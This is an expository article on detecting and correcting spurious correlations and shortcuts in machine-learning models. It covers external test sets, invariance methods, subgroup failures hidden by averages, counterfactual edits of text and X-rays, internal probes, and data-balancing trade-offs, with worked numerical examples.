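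The ordinary SQuAD test had a τ of 0.70. Two of the external datasets, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, had values of only 0.25 and 0.09, so they were worse guides to reliance on shortcuts than a test on familiar data. The model that did best on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

Štefánik and colleagues then trained new models on the external datasets and found that they learned the same kinds of shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about 15% to 16% of their accuracy when SQuAD's shortcuts did not work, compared with 3% for a model trained on SQuAD. However, shared shortcuts do not fully explain the datasets' rankings, because TriviaQA was one of the best datasets for detecting reliance on those shortcuts. Unusual text formats in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions may also have affected the rankings.

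A developer should therefore choose an external dataset whose makers used different methods, and check whether the suspected clue still predicts the label there. A dataset from another university is not independent for this test if its workers followed similar instructions.

### Comparing several environments

With data from several hospitals or countries, a developer can look for relationships that stay the same in all of them. *Invariant causal prediction*, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this in four steps:

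1. Choose a set of features and use it to predict the label.
2. Check whether the prediction rule and the distribution of its errors are the same in every environment.
3. Repeat this for every possible set of features, and discard the sets that fail.
4. Keep only the features that belong to all the remaining sets.

The method assumes that the causes of the label affect it in the same way everywhere, with the same amount of noise. In Arjovsky and colleagues' small model, X₁ causes Y and its best weight is the same in every environment, but the noise in Y varies. The errors of the correct rule have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another, so with enough data the method would discard even the correct set of variables.

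Invariant risk minimization avoids this problem because it requires only the best prediction rule to stay the same, not the size of the errors. It can also build its own features from raw images. In its practical form, it trains a model f to minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ)² ]

where Rₑ(f) is the average error in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope measures how quickly the error would change if someone multiplied all the model's outputs by a number slightly above 1. If it is zero in every environment, no such rescaling would suit one environment better than another. A clue that is more reliable in some environments tends to produce non-zero slopes, so the penalty discourages its use.

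Both methods need environments in which the artefact varies, which the COVID-19 data do not provide. Each collection contains only one diagnosis, so no correlation with diagnosis can be measured within a collection and compared across collections. Methods that remove every trace of the source do not help either. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the source and the diagnosis are perfectly correlated, so removing one would remove the other.

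Small variations between training environments may not be enough. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes experiments on digits whose colour agreed with the label in 90% of the pictures in one training environment and 80% in another, but only 10% in the test environment. Standard methods did badly in the test environment. Adding a training environment with 70% agreement left a large gap, but adding one with 20% agreement greatly reduced it.

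Averaging may explain much of this improvement. In the usual version of these data, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. If the environments are the same size, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time after the first addition, but only 63% after the second. Shape is then the better clue in the pooled data, so even ordinary training should favour it.

Evidence that invariance methods help on more realistic data is weak. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods for generalising to new environments on seven image datasets. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, did as well as the best of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the improvements in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation. These comparisons measured accuracy, so a relationship that varies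 between environments may still be a useful warning sign. However, they give developers little reason to assume that an invariance method has removed the artefacts.

### Failures that an average hides

Comparisons like these usually report average accuracy on the new data. Models that do better on familiar data often do better on new data too, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the averages can conceal them. An invented example shows how. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B on familiar images, and the two have these results on images from a new hospital:

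| New images | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 700 | 490 (70%) | 504 (72%) |
| Group of 300 | 285 (95%) | 210 (70%) |
| All 1,000 | 775 (77.5%) | 714 (71.4%) |

Model A looks better in both hospitals, but it is worse for 70% of the new patients.

Salaudeen and colleagues at MIT developed OODSelect, a method for finding such groups. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the familiar data and record which new examples each one classifies correctly. An algorithm then searches for a group of new examples on which the models that score best on the familiar data tend to do worst. Because a search through so many examples could find a pattern by chance, they then check the pattern on models left out of the search.

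Researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on images from the training collections and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86 across all the new images, but −0.60 in a group of 55,000 that made up 77% of them. In other datasets, the largest groups with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower contained 47% of the examples in a set of online comments, about 25% in a set of wildlife pictures and 6% in a set of sketches.

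These groups were not just collections of difficult images. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero. Random labelling errors would also bring the correlation closer to zero, but consistent differences in labelling might not. If the new hospital used a stricter definition of disease, the models that had best learned the old definition could do worst on borderline cases, even without using an irrelevant feature.

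OODSelect also does not identify the feature responsible. In the X-ray group, certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were somewhat more common than in the full set, but this does not show which feature the models used. AI-generated descriptions were not reliable enough to identify it either.

In the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations show a tendency across many models, which is weaker than showing that the single best model came last. They are still a good reason to examine groups of patients separately when a model passes an external test.

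### Why incidental correlations pass

All these tests depend on a correlation being present or on its changing between datasets. They do not test whether the label depends on the feature. Grass behind cows would therefore give different results from "cat" in SNLI only where the second dataset matters:

| Test | "Cat" as a sign of contradiction | Grass as a sign of a cow |
|---|---|---|
| z statistic or partial-input baseline | Detects the clue | Detects the clue |
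| New sample from the intended population | Correlation should fade | Correlation should persist |
| External test on similar data | Clue stops helping | Clue keeps helping |
| Comparison of similar environments | Relationship should vary | Relationship may stay the same |

A developer could test the model on photographs of cows in Danish barns, where the correlation between cows and grass fails. But the fall in accuracy would look the same as one caused by an artefact, and it would not show whether grass determines what counts as a cow.

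The COVID-19 networks may have used correlations that also held in the external dataset. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at every hospital 60% of patients with COVID-19 are men, compared with 45% of other patients. A rule that gives men a higher score would then have an AUC of (0.60 + 0.55)/2, or 0.575, at every hospital without using any evidence from the lungs. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues did not treat the half of the performance that remained on Dataset II as proof that the network had recognised the disease.

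*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes the chest drain as a typical shortcut for pneumothorax. A model that detects drains could pass several external tests and still miss untreated patients. Testing at more hospitals would not reveal the problem if doctors there used drains in the same way. The developer would have to measure performance separately on pneumothorax patients without a drain, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did.

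## How can one test whether a model relies on a feature that does not bear on the label?

When a correlation also holds outside the training data, a model that relies on it can do well on every external test. To detect this reliance, a tester has to change the feature or find cases where it misleads.

Whether the correct label depends on a feature and whether a model's output depends on it are separate questions. Someone who edits one feature of an input can ask both, by checking whether a careful annotator would change the label and whether the model changes its output:

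| | Output stays the same | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label stays the same | The model is right to ignore the feature | The model relies on an irrelevant feature, such as grass behind a cow |
| Correct label changes | The model misses a relevant feature, such as "not" | The model uses a relevant feature, though perhaps not correctly |

Finding a clue in the training data does not prove that a model uses it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of natural language inference in which models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use the clues available in one sentence alone.

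### Showing the feature without the object

One simple test is to give a classifier pictures that contain the suspected feature but not the object. Neuhaus and colleagues did this for ImageNet, whose hummingbird pictures often include bird feeders.

In one study, researchers looked for suspicious features by splitting a network's evidence for each class into components. For each of the ten most promising components, they started from a plain grey image and adjusted it to activate the component more strongly. They then showed a person the generated image and the training pictures that activated the component most. The person marked the feature as spurious if, for example, the image generated for the hummingbird class showed a feeder but no hummingbird. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 features remained, in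 233 of the 1,000 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real pictures of these features without the objects, searching nine million other photographs and adding some from Flickr. The four classifiers that mistook feeders for hummingbirds also labelled graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They chose "hummingbird" for pictures of bees on a feeder, although "bee" was also an available label. The ordinary ImageNet test set could not reveal most of these errors, because it contains few pictures of a feeder alone.

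For 100 of the features, the researchers collected 75 such pictures each. They scored classifiers by AUC, which here is the probability that a real hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" score than a feeder without one. These are the averages over the 100 features for two network designs:

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
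| ViT-B | A larger version, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | A larger version, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |

The larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for some of these features, including bird feeders, which may be why it helped. Even so, an AUC of 0.917 means that the feature alone outscored the real object in about one comparison in twelve. More accurate models did not always rely less on these features. With ordinary ImageNet training, ConvNeXt-L was more accurate than ViT-B but had a lower AUC.

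However, Neuhaus and colleagues kept a picture only if at least two of four classifiers had already mislabelled it, so the pictures were not a random sample. One of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt, which may have put the larger one at a disadvantage. The collection shows that these errors occur, but to measure how often they occur, a tester should choose pictures of feeders without looking at any classifier's answers.

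Newer models that answer questions about images make similar mistakes. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) automated the search for these mistakes in three such models, covering 380 kinds of object. They found more than 19,000 groups of similar photographs in which a model reported an object that was not there.

### Making the feature and the label unrelated

A model that relies on feeders to detect birds may report a bird when an image shows only a feeder, or miss a bird when there is no feeder. To measure both errors, a tester can sort images into four groups by whether the object (the bird) is present and whether the cue (the feeder) is present.

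In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) automated this for models that answer questions about images. They asked GPT-4, a language model, to list things that often appear near an object, and used an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly each of those things was visible. They then asked the model under test whether it could see the object in the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking.

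Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes, but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When an image contained no hydrant, the model was also seven times as likely to report one in a street scene as in a random image. Across the objects in one dataset, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% when the most influential cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent.

Hosseini and colleagues tried up to 32 cues for each object and kept the one with the largest effect, so chance will have enlarged some of these gaps. But they compared the gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the effects were real.

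A test set with equal numbers of images in all four groups has no correlation between the cue and the object, so a model gains nothing by using the cue. Finding enough exceptions is difficult, however. In the cow-and-camel photographs, only 25 cows stand on sand, so a balanced set can contain at most 100 pictures. If a model recognised 20 of those 25 cows, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on them would run from about 61% to 91%.

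Balancing one cue also leaves other differences. Hydrants in warehouses might be smaller or more dimly lit than hydrants on streets, which would make them harder to recognise even for a model that ignored the surroundings. Badgeley and colleagues found that their fracture model did no better than guessing only when they matched hip X-rays on hospital variables as well as patient traits.

### Changing only the feature

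Editing an input avoids many of these differences, because the tester compares each example with a changed version of itself. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose examples that contain the feature.
2. Remove or replace the feature, and leave everything else alone.
3. Check that the feature is gone and that the correct label is the same.
4. Compare the model's outputs for the two versions of each example.

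*Causal-HalBench* (2025) applies this idea to images, using edited pictures to measure how much models rely on the fact that certain objects usually appear together. All the models it evaluated did so to some degree.

Edits often change more than the tester intended. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They used another language model to rewrite texts, for example from a negative to a positive tone. The rewriting model also tended to correct typos, so a higher score could reflect either change.

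Their solution was to rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites. In an invented example, a reward model adds 0.5 points for a positive tone and 1 point for the absence of typos:

| Version | Tone | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 0 |
| First rewrite | Positive | No | 1.5 |
| Second rewrite | Negative | No | 1 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 1.5, three times the true effect of tone. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct value of 0.5, because neither contains typos.

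Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. It would fail if, for instance, positive rewrites were consistently longer than negative ones and the reward model gave longer text higher scores.

### Finding and confirming cues in text

Editing can test only the cues that someone already suspects, and people may not think of all of them. *UNMASK* automates the process for text, from proposing cues to checking whether a model uses them. Its main test used the large inference dataset MultiNLI and two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

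GPT-4o, a language model, read small batches of examples without their labels and proposed patterns that should not be necessary for the task. It also wrote each pattern as a line of code so that a computer could check any example for it. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172 of the 625 candidate patterns.

A statistical test checked for correlation by comparing how often each pattern occurred with each label. Patterns had to pass again on examples that the first test had not used. The ten highest-scoring patterns went on to the next stage.

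One test compares a model's error rates on examples with and without the cue. The most informative examples have the cue but not its usual label. Suppose a model wrongly predicts contradiction for 12% of non-contradiction examples whose hypothesis contains a negation word, and for 5% of those whose hypothesis doesn't. The difference suggests that the model relies on negation, but sentences with negation could also be harder in other ways. All ten cues passed this stage for both models.

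GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove each cue without changing the correct label. The code checked that the cue was gone, and a model from a different company checked that the label still applied. A cue counted as confirmed if removing it lowered the tested model's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than 3 percentage points on average.

The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. Five of the cues show the range of results:

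| Cue | Associated label | Average fall (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 6.8 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
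| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

RoBERTa's probabilities fell by less than 3 points for the cues that only BERT used. Both models had trained on the same data, so one could not have predicted this difference from the correlations in that data.

The last cue had the strongest correlation of the ten, with odds of contradiction about ten times as high when it was present. *UNMASK* treats the result as a sign that neither model relies on the cue, but the result is better described as inconclusive. The fall was about as large as the one for negation words, and with only 27 edited examples, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed in BERT.

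Some edits may also have changed the label by mistake. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the label, but for sentence pairs only 45 of 50 did. The other five were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits had changed the label, even a perfect model would have responded to them, and its average probability could have fallen by up to 10 percentage points.

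This cannot easily explain the cues that only BERT used, because RoBERTa barely reacted to the same edited sentences. It could explain part of the smaller effects shared by both models. The edits also removed any cues that occurred together, so each fall is an upper limit on the effect of a single cue.

*UNMASK* also tested BERT on film reviews, where the cues were words such as "excellent" and "terrible". The edits confirmed none of the 13 cues that had enough examples to test, which suggests that BERT did not depend on those particular words. It may still use words of praise in general, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment and so presumably replaced "excellent" with another favourable expression.

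In a third dataset, where the task was to detect toxic comments, the edits confirmed that both models used all ten cues. Removing religious words lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. An insult often makes a comment toxic but mentioning a religion does not, so someone still has to judge whether a model should use each feature that the edits confirm.

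*UNMASK* can count words, but it can't detect writing style, topic or subtle shifts in tone, because every cue has to fit into a line of code.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Medical images are harder to edit because even an expert may not notice an unintended change. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds signs of a disease to real chest X-rays, to test whether a model that detects many diseases uses signs of one as evidence of another.

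RoentMod combines an existing X-ray generator with a general method for altering images. It adds random noise to the original X-ray, then removes noise step by step, guided by a text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". The amount of added noise controls how much the image can change.

Two radiologists examined 800 edited images without seeing the prompts and considered 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of the images. The other two, emphysema and small lung nodules, appeared less reliably, so the researchers left them out of the later tests.

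Cooke and colleagues then took X-rays with no recorded disease, added one disease to each, and ran four existing models on the images before and after the change. The models' probabilities were not directly comparable, so the team converted each probability to a percentile among that model's predictions for the whole dataset.

Adding one disease changed every model's predictions for other diseases; for example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. Ark+ was the least affected model overall, but its scores for the other diseases still rose by 20 to 58 percentile points when RoentMod added a lung mass.

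Some of these changes were reasonable. RoentMod often enlarged the heart without being prompted to, in 35% to 50% of the images for most other diseases and in 92% of those with fluid in the lungs. A higher score for an enlarged heart could therefore be correct. Unrequested edits like this are less likely to explain the hernia scores, because most edited images contained no medically unrelated disease.

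Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the editing process might also leave traces that people can't see but models can detect. One could check for this by passing the original X-ray through the same process without adding a disease, then comparing the two processed images. This follows the same logic as rewriting a text twice.

A real correlation between diseases makes the result even harder to interpret. Pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer, so a model might reasonably raise its estimate of pneumonia when a mass is present. That would improve a forecast of how many patients have pneumonia, but would be less useful to a radiologist who has already seen the mass.

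Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of real and edited images. It responded much less to unrelated diseases than the existing models did. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital that supplied no training images, its AUC for five of six diseases was 0.01 to 0.11 higher than that of a model trained only on real images from the same American source. However, when one disease was present, it tended to underestimate others, because the researchers had added only one disease to each edited training image.

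### When the feature should matter

A model may use a context-dependent feature such as "not" and ignore everything else. Simply deleting the feature is the wrong test for this, because the correct answer often changes too.

One can test whether a model relies on a feature by using examples that all contain the feature but have different correct labels. HANS, a test that Tom McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, does this for word overlap in language inference. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only some hypotheses follow from their premises. A model that always predicts entailment when the words overlap would score 100% on the hypotheses that follow and 0% on the rest.

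Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with a subset of ordinary MultiNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise. They tested models trained on MultiNLI on both sets:

| Model | Test | Accuracy when the hypothesis follows | Accuracy when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% |
| BERT-base | MultiNLI subset | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9% | 56.2% |
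| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI subset | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to depend heavily on word overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on the MultiNLI subset. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the new context that each test introduces. HANS contains passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and words such as "probably" that weaken a claim. These are rare in MultiNLI, so a model could fail on HANS because it had not learned to interpret them.

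For this reason, the 56.2% probably overstates the reliance on overlap. The 93.6% may understate it, since ordinary examples can contain other clues, such as negation words, that help a model reject a hypothesis. A tester could separate the explanations by including passive sentences with little word overlap. If the model failed on those too, passives would be at least part of the problem.

For a single word, it helps to use two kinds of edit. Take the premise "The shop was open all day":

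| Hypothesis | Correct label | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| "The shop did not open" | Contradiction | Starting point |
| "The shop stayed shut" | Contradiction | Whether the model needs the word "not" |
| "The shop did not close at noon" | Entailment | Whether "not" is enough for the model to predict contradiction |

A model that relies on the meaning of the sentences should give the same answer for the first two and a different one for the third. *UNMASK* uses edits like "The shop stayed shut", which remove the negation word but keep the label. These edits can show when a model relies too heavily on negation words, even though negation matters to the label.

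### Looking inside the model

All these tests compare inputs and outputs. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity, usually to find out which features it has detected. A common method is to train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a feature from that activity.

A successful probe shows that the model has encoded the feature, but not that the feature affects its answers. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on data in which word overlap no longer predicted the label. A probe could still detect overlap with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% after ordinary training. This makes sense for a feature that the model needs in combination with others, just as a reader must notice the "not" in "not good" to understand the phrase.

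Removing the feature from the model's internal representations is a stronger test, because the researcher can see whether performance changes. When Joshi and colleagues removed word overlap, accuracy dropped sharply on non-entailment examples with high overlap. Removing an irrelevant punctuation mark they had added to the data in the same way made little difference.

Even these interventions can be hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues point out that changing one internal component often affects several behaviours, and that the same change may have different effects on similar inputs. They give the example of a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. If a component is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form, it could represent either "doctor" or "male". One can't tell which from the training data, but could by testing the model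 on sentences about female doctors and men with other jobs.

Heat maps, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that most affect an output, are also unreliable. Cooke and colleagues cite studies in which the maps stayed nearly the same after researchers randomised the model's weights.

Measurements of attention, roughly how much weight a model gives to each part of its input, can mislead in another way. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, studied whether low attention to an image could reveal that a model had mentioned a non-existent object. They found that the pattern could disappear or reverse when they combined words from different positions in a description. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

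| Position in the description | Attention for real objects | Attention for non-existent objects |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% (90 mentions) | 8% (20 mentions) |
| Late | 30% (10 mentions) | 25% (80 mentions) |
| All mentions | 12% | about 22% |

At each position, the model's attention to the image is lower when it mentions a non-existent object than when it mentions a real one. Combining the positions makes attention look higher for non-existent objects, because most of them are mentioned late, when attention is higher for every object.

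Evidence from inside a model is therefore more useful for finding features the model might rely on than for proving that it does. Neuhaus and colleagues, for example, found the bird feeder feature among a network's components and then confirmed its effect with real photographs.

### A procedure for one feature

One can combine these tests with tests of whether a correlation holds outside the dataset. Suppose a developer wants to use an ImageNet classifier to count hummingbirds with garden cameras, and suspects that the classifier relies on bird feeders.

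1. **Define the label and the population.** The label is "a hummingbird is visible", and the population is pictures from cameras that point at garden feeders.
2. **Decide whether the feature is relevant.** Removing the feeder from a picture would not remove the bird, so the label does not depend on it. If it did, the developer would need to keep the feature and vary its context, as HANS does.
3. **Test the model's reliance.** The developer edits feeders out of hummingbird pictures and collects pictures of feeders without birds. If the outputs hardly change and there are no extra false alarms, in a large enough sample, the feeder is probably not a problem for this model.
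4. **Measure the correlation in the population.** Every garden picture contains a feeder, with or without a bird. The feeder was a useful clue in ImageNet but provides no information here.
5. **Consider the errors.** A classifier that relies on the feeder could count a hummingbird in picture after picture of an empty garden, which would make the counts useless.

The answer could be different for someone searching a collection of holiday photographs. Feeders may still be a good sign of hummingbirds there, and a few pictures of empty feeders in the results would do little harm.

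## Do the two kinds need different remedies?

A remedy that works for one correlation can do harm with another. Making a feature and a label independent in the training data brings the data closer to the intended population if the correlation was an artefact, but further from it if the correlation was real. Removing a feature can also take away information the model needs if the label depends on that feature.

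### Correcting the sample

The best remedy for an artefact is to collect data in a way that doesn't create it. Dataset builders could vary the instructions so that workers don't all fall back on "cat", or collect X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals. A model trained on the new data may score lower on the old test set, but this is no real loss, because the old score partly depended on a clue that the model won't have in use.

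If new data are too expensive, a developer can resample the old data to match the rate in the population, which need not be an even split. In the earlier invented example, 240 of the 300 hypotheses with "cat" (80%) were contradictions, compared with 40% in a new dataset. Keeping the 60 other hypotheses and a random 40 of the 240 contradictions would lower the rate to 40%. Giving each of the 240 contradictions a weight of one-sixth would do the same without discarding any data.

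Resampling needs examples of every combination, so it cannot work if one collection contains only COVID-19 cases and the other contains none. Discarding data can also do harm. Compton and colleagues found that equalising disease rates between two hospitals tended to help more when the original rates were further apart, but sometimes produced a worse model than leaving the data unchanged.

### Balancing away a real correlation

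The same technique has a different effect on an incidental correlation. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study *joint balancing*, which gives each example the weight

p(label) × p(feature) / p(label, feature)

In the cow-and-camel photographs, half the animals are cows and half the pictures show grass, so the weights are:

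| Photographs | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53 | 250 |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 0.25/0.025, or 10 | 250 |
| Camel on sand | 475 | about 0.53 | 250 |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 10 | 250 |

The background now indicates the correct animal only half the time, so a model does better by using the animal's shape. The model's accuracy rises from 0% to 90% for animals on unusual ground but falls from 95% to 90% on ordinary photographs. This trade-off is worthwhile only if errors on the unusual cases matter enough or if the correlation may not last.

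Schrouff and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on images of digits. They added a coloured strip that usually indicated whether the digit was smaller or larger than 5. A network trained on these images was right 93.7% of the time on similar images, 71.7% of the time when the colour was unrelated to the digit, and 38.0% of the time in its worst group. After joint balancing, accuracy was 88.0% when the colour was unrelated to the digit and 83.6% in the worst group. If the balanced network ignores the colour, it should also score about 88% when the colour is informative, roughly six points below the first network.

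Balancing had a larger drawback when the researchers trained a language model to predict whether readers found a product review helpful. They had added letters to common words such as "the" and made these altered words correlate with the rating. Balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 9.2% to 39.9%. But on data like its training set, the balanced model was right only 57.4% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a model trained without joint balancing.

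Schrouff and colleagues trace this difference to the direction of causation. A digit's identity determines its shape, but a review's text influences its rating, and in that case balancing can create a new correlation. Suppose two websites each have 100 detailed and 100 brief reviews, and readers of site A are more generous:

| Website | Helpful, detailed reviews | Helpful, brief reviews | All helpful | All unhelpful |
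|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 130 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 70 | 130 |

A developer balances the ratings by randomly cutting each group of 130 reviews to 70. Before the cut, half the reviews on each site were detailed. Afterwards, about 42% of site A's reviews are detailed, compared with 58% of site B's. The site no longer predicts the rating, but it now predicts how detailed a review is. For tasks like this, Schrouff and colleagues recommend leaving the data unbalanced and penalising the model during training if its outputs depend on the irrelevant feature.

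When a green cross on the digit images also correlated with the label, balancing only the colour of the strip left accuracy in the worst group at just 55.5%.

A developer can sometimes avoid the exchange by giving the model better evidence about the core feature. A shape cue that was right 99% of the time would outweigh the background even in the original photographs, so balancing would cost nothing. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show the same effect in a linear regression. One variable causes the outcome, and a second is correlated with the first but has no effect on the outcome. If every source of variation has a variance of 1 and the first variable is measured with an error of variance s, the weights are

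- 3/(3 + 2s) on the cause
- s/(3 + 2s) on the other variable

With perfect measurement, the incidental feature has a weight of 0 and the other feature has a weight of 1. When s is 1, those weights are 0.2 and 0.6. A sharper image or a better test can therefore reduce a model's reliance on an incidental feature without making the data less representative of the world.

### Balancing words and their combinations

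In text, the features to balance include every word and every combination of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky showed with phrases such as "very good" and "not bad" that a model can exploit pairs of words even when each single word is balanced. Their next example shows what happens when someone balances the pairs too. It uses the XOR function, whose value is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

| Inputs | Original label | Label added to balance the pair |
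|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the four original examples, the two inputs together determine the label, though neither predicts it alone. Balancing the pairs means adding each one again with the opposite label, which leaves eight examples with nothing to learn. Negation works like XOR, since "not" and the adjective after it together determine the sentiment, so complete balancing would remove the rule a model should learn.

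Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and still leave enough to learn from. They accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation.

Dataset builders have often balanced text indirectly through *adversarial filtering*, which discards examples that an existing model finds easy. Newer models usually scored well on the filtered datasets within a year or two. Accuracy rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG, a test of common sense, and from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that larger models find subtler correlations, but the scores would also rise if the models got better at the task.

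### When the model needs the feature

Joshi and colleagues compared remedies for an irrelevant feature with remedies for features that the label depends on. To create the irrelevant feature, they added two exclamation marks to the hypothesis in a quarter of their MultiNLI examples and gave 90% of those examples the neutral label. The relevant features, negation and word overlap, were already in the data.

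To test balancing, they made the three labels equally common among examples with the exclamation marks and among those without. A model trained on one group was about as accurate on the other. But when they did the same for word overlap, a model trained only on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in its training data.

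The two groups require different knowledge. High-overlap examples may require a model to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while low-overlap examples may require it to know that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. Balancing removes a correlation but doesn't supply this knowledge. The test was severe because the model had no low-overlap examples to learn from. Joshi and colleagues think balancing still helps with such features because it gives more weight to rare, difficult combinations such as double negatives.

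In their removal tests, deleting word overlap hurt accuracy but deleting the exclamation marks barely did. They removed each feature in rounds, each time training a simple classifier to detect the feature in the model's internal representation and then deleting the direction that the classifier used. The large drop for word overlap came after about 300 rounds, when the classifier could no longer detect overlap well, and average accuracy fell too. When they removed negation, accuracy held up better at first and then fell suddenly.

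Balancing, by contrast, leaves a feature that the model needs in its representation. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could extract each feature after different kinds of training, on a scale where higher numbers mean easier:

| Training method | Exclamation marks | Negation | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Balanced by discarding examples | 10.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
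| Focused on the worst group | 14.7 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

Both remedies made exclamation marks much harder to extract, but negation and overlap stayed as easy to extract or became easier. Two other methods barely changed how easy exclamation marks were to extract, so some remedies fail to remove even an irrelevant feature.

### Scrambling the reasons or everything else

Kaushik and colleagues tested the difference between relevant and irrelevant words on a larger scale. People had marked the words that justified each label. The researchers replaced either the marked words or all the others with random words in the training data, then tested the models on unaltered text. The reviews for training were about films, and the reviews from another source were from Yelp, where people review businesses. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

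| Task and model | Words replaced | Same source | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, support vector machine | Marked | −11 | −28.7 |
| Reviews, support vector machine | Others | −10 | +1.5 |
| Reviews, BERT | Marked | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| Reviews, BERT | Others | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | Marked | −19.7 | −22.3 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | Others | −6.2 | −4.8 |

The trade-off is clearest in the support vector machine, the simpler classifier. The unmarked words added about 10 points on film reviews but none on Yelp. In earlier work on these film reviews, "horror" was among the strongest signs of a negative review and "romance" of a positive one. Such words help classify film reviews but are little use for restaurant reviews.

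BERT's results fit the pattern less well, because replacing the unmarked words also lowered its accuracy on Yelp. Random words make sentences ungrammatical, which may affect BERT more. The amount of noise also differed, because reviews contain far more unmarked words than marked ones, while many of the chosen sentence pairs contained more marked words. The pattern did not appear when Kaushik and colleagues used words picked out by a model's attention instead of words marked by people.

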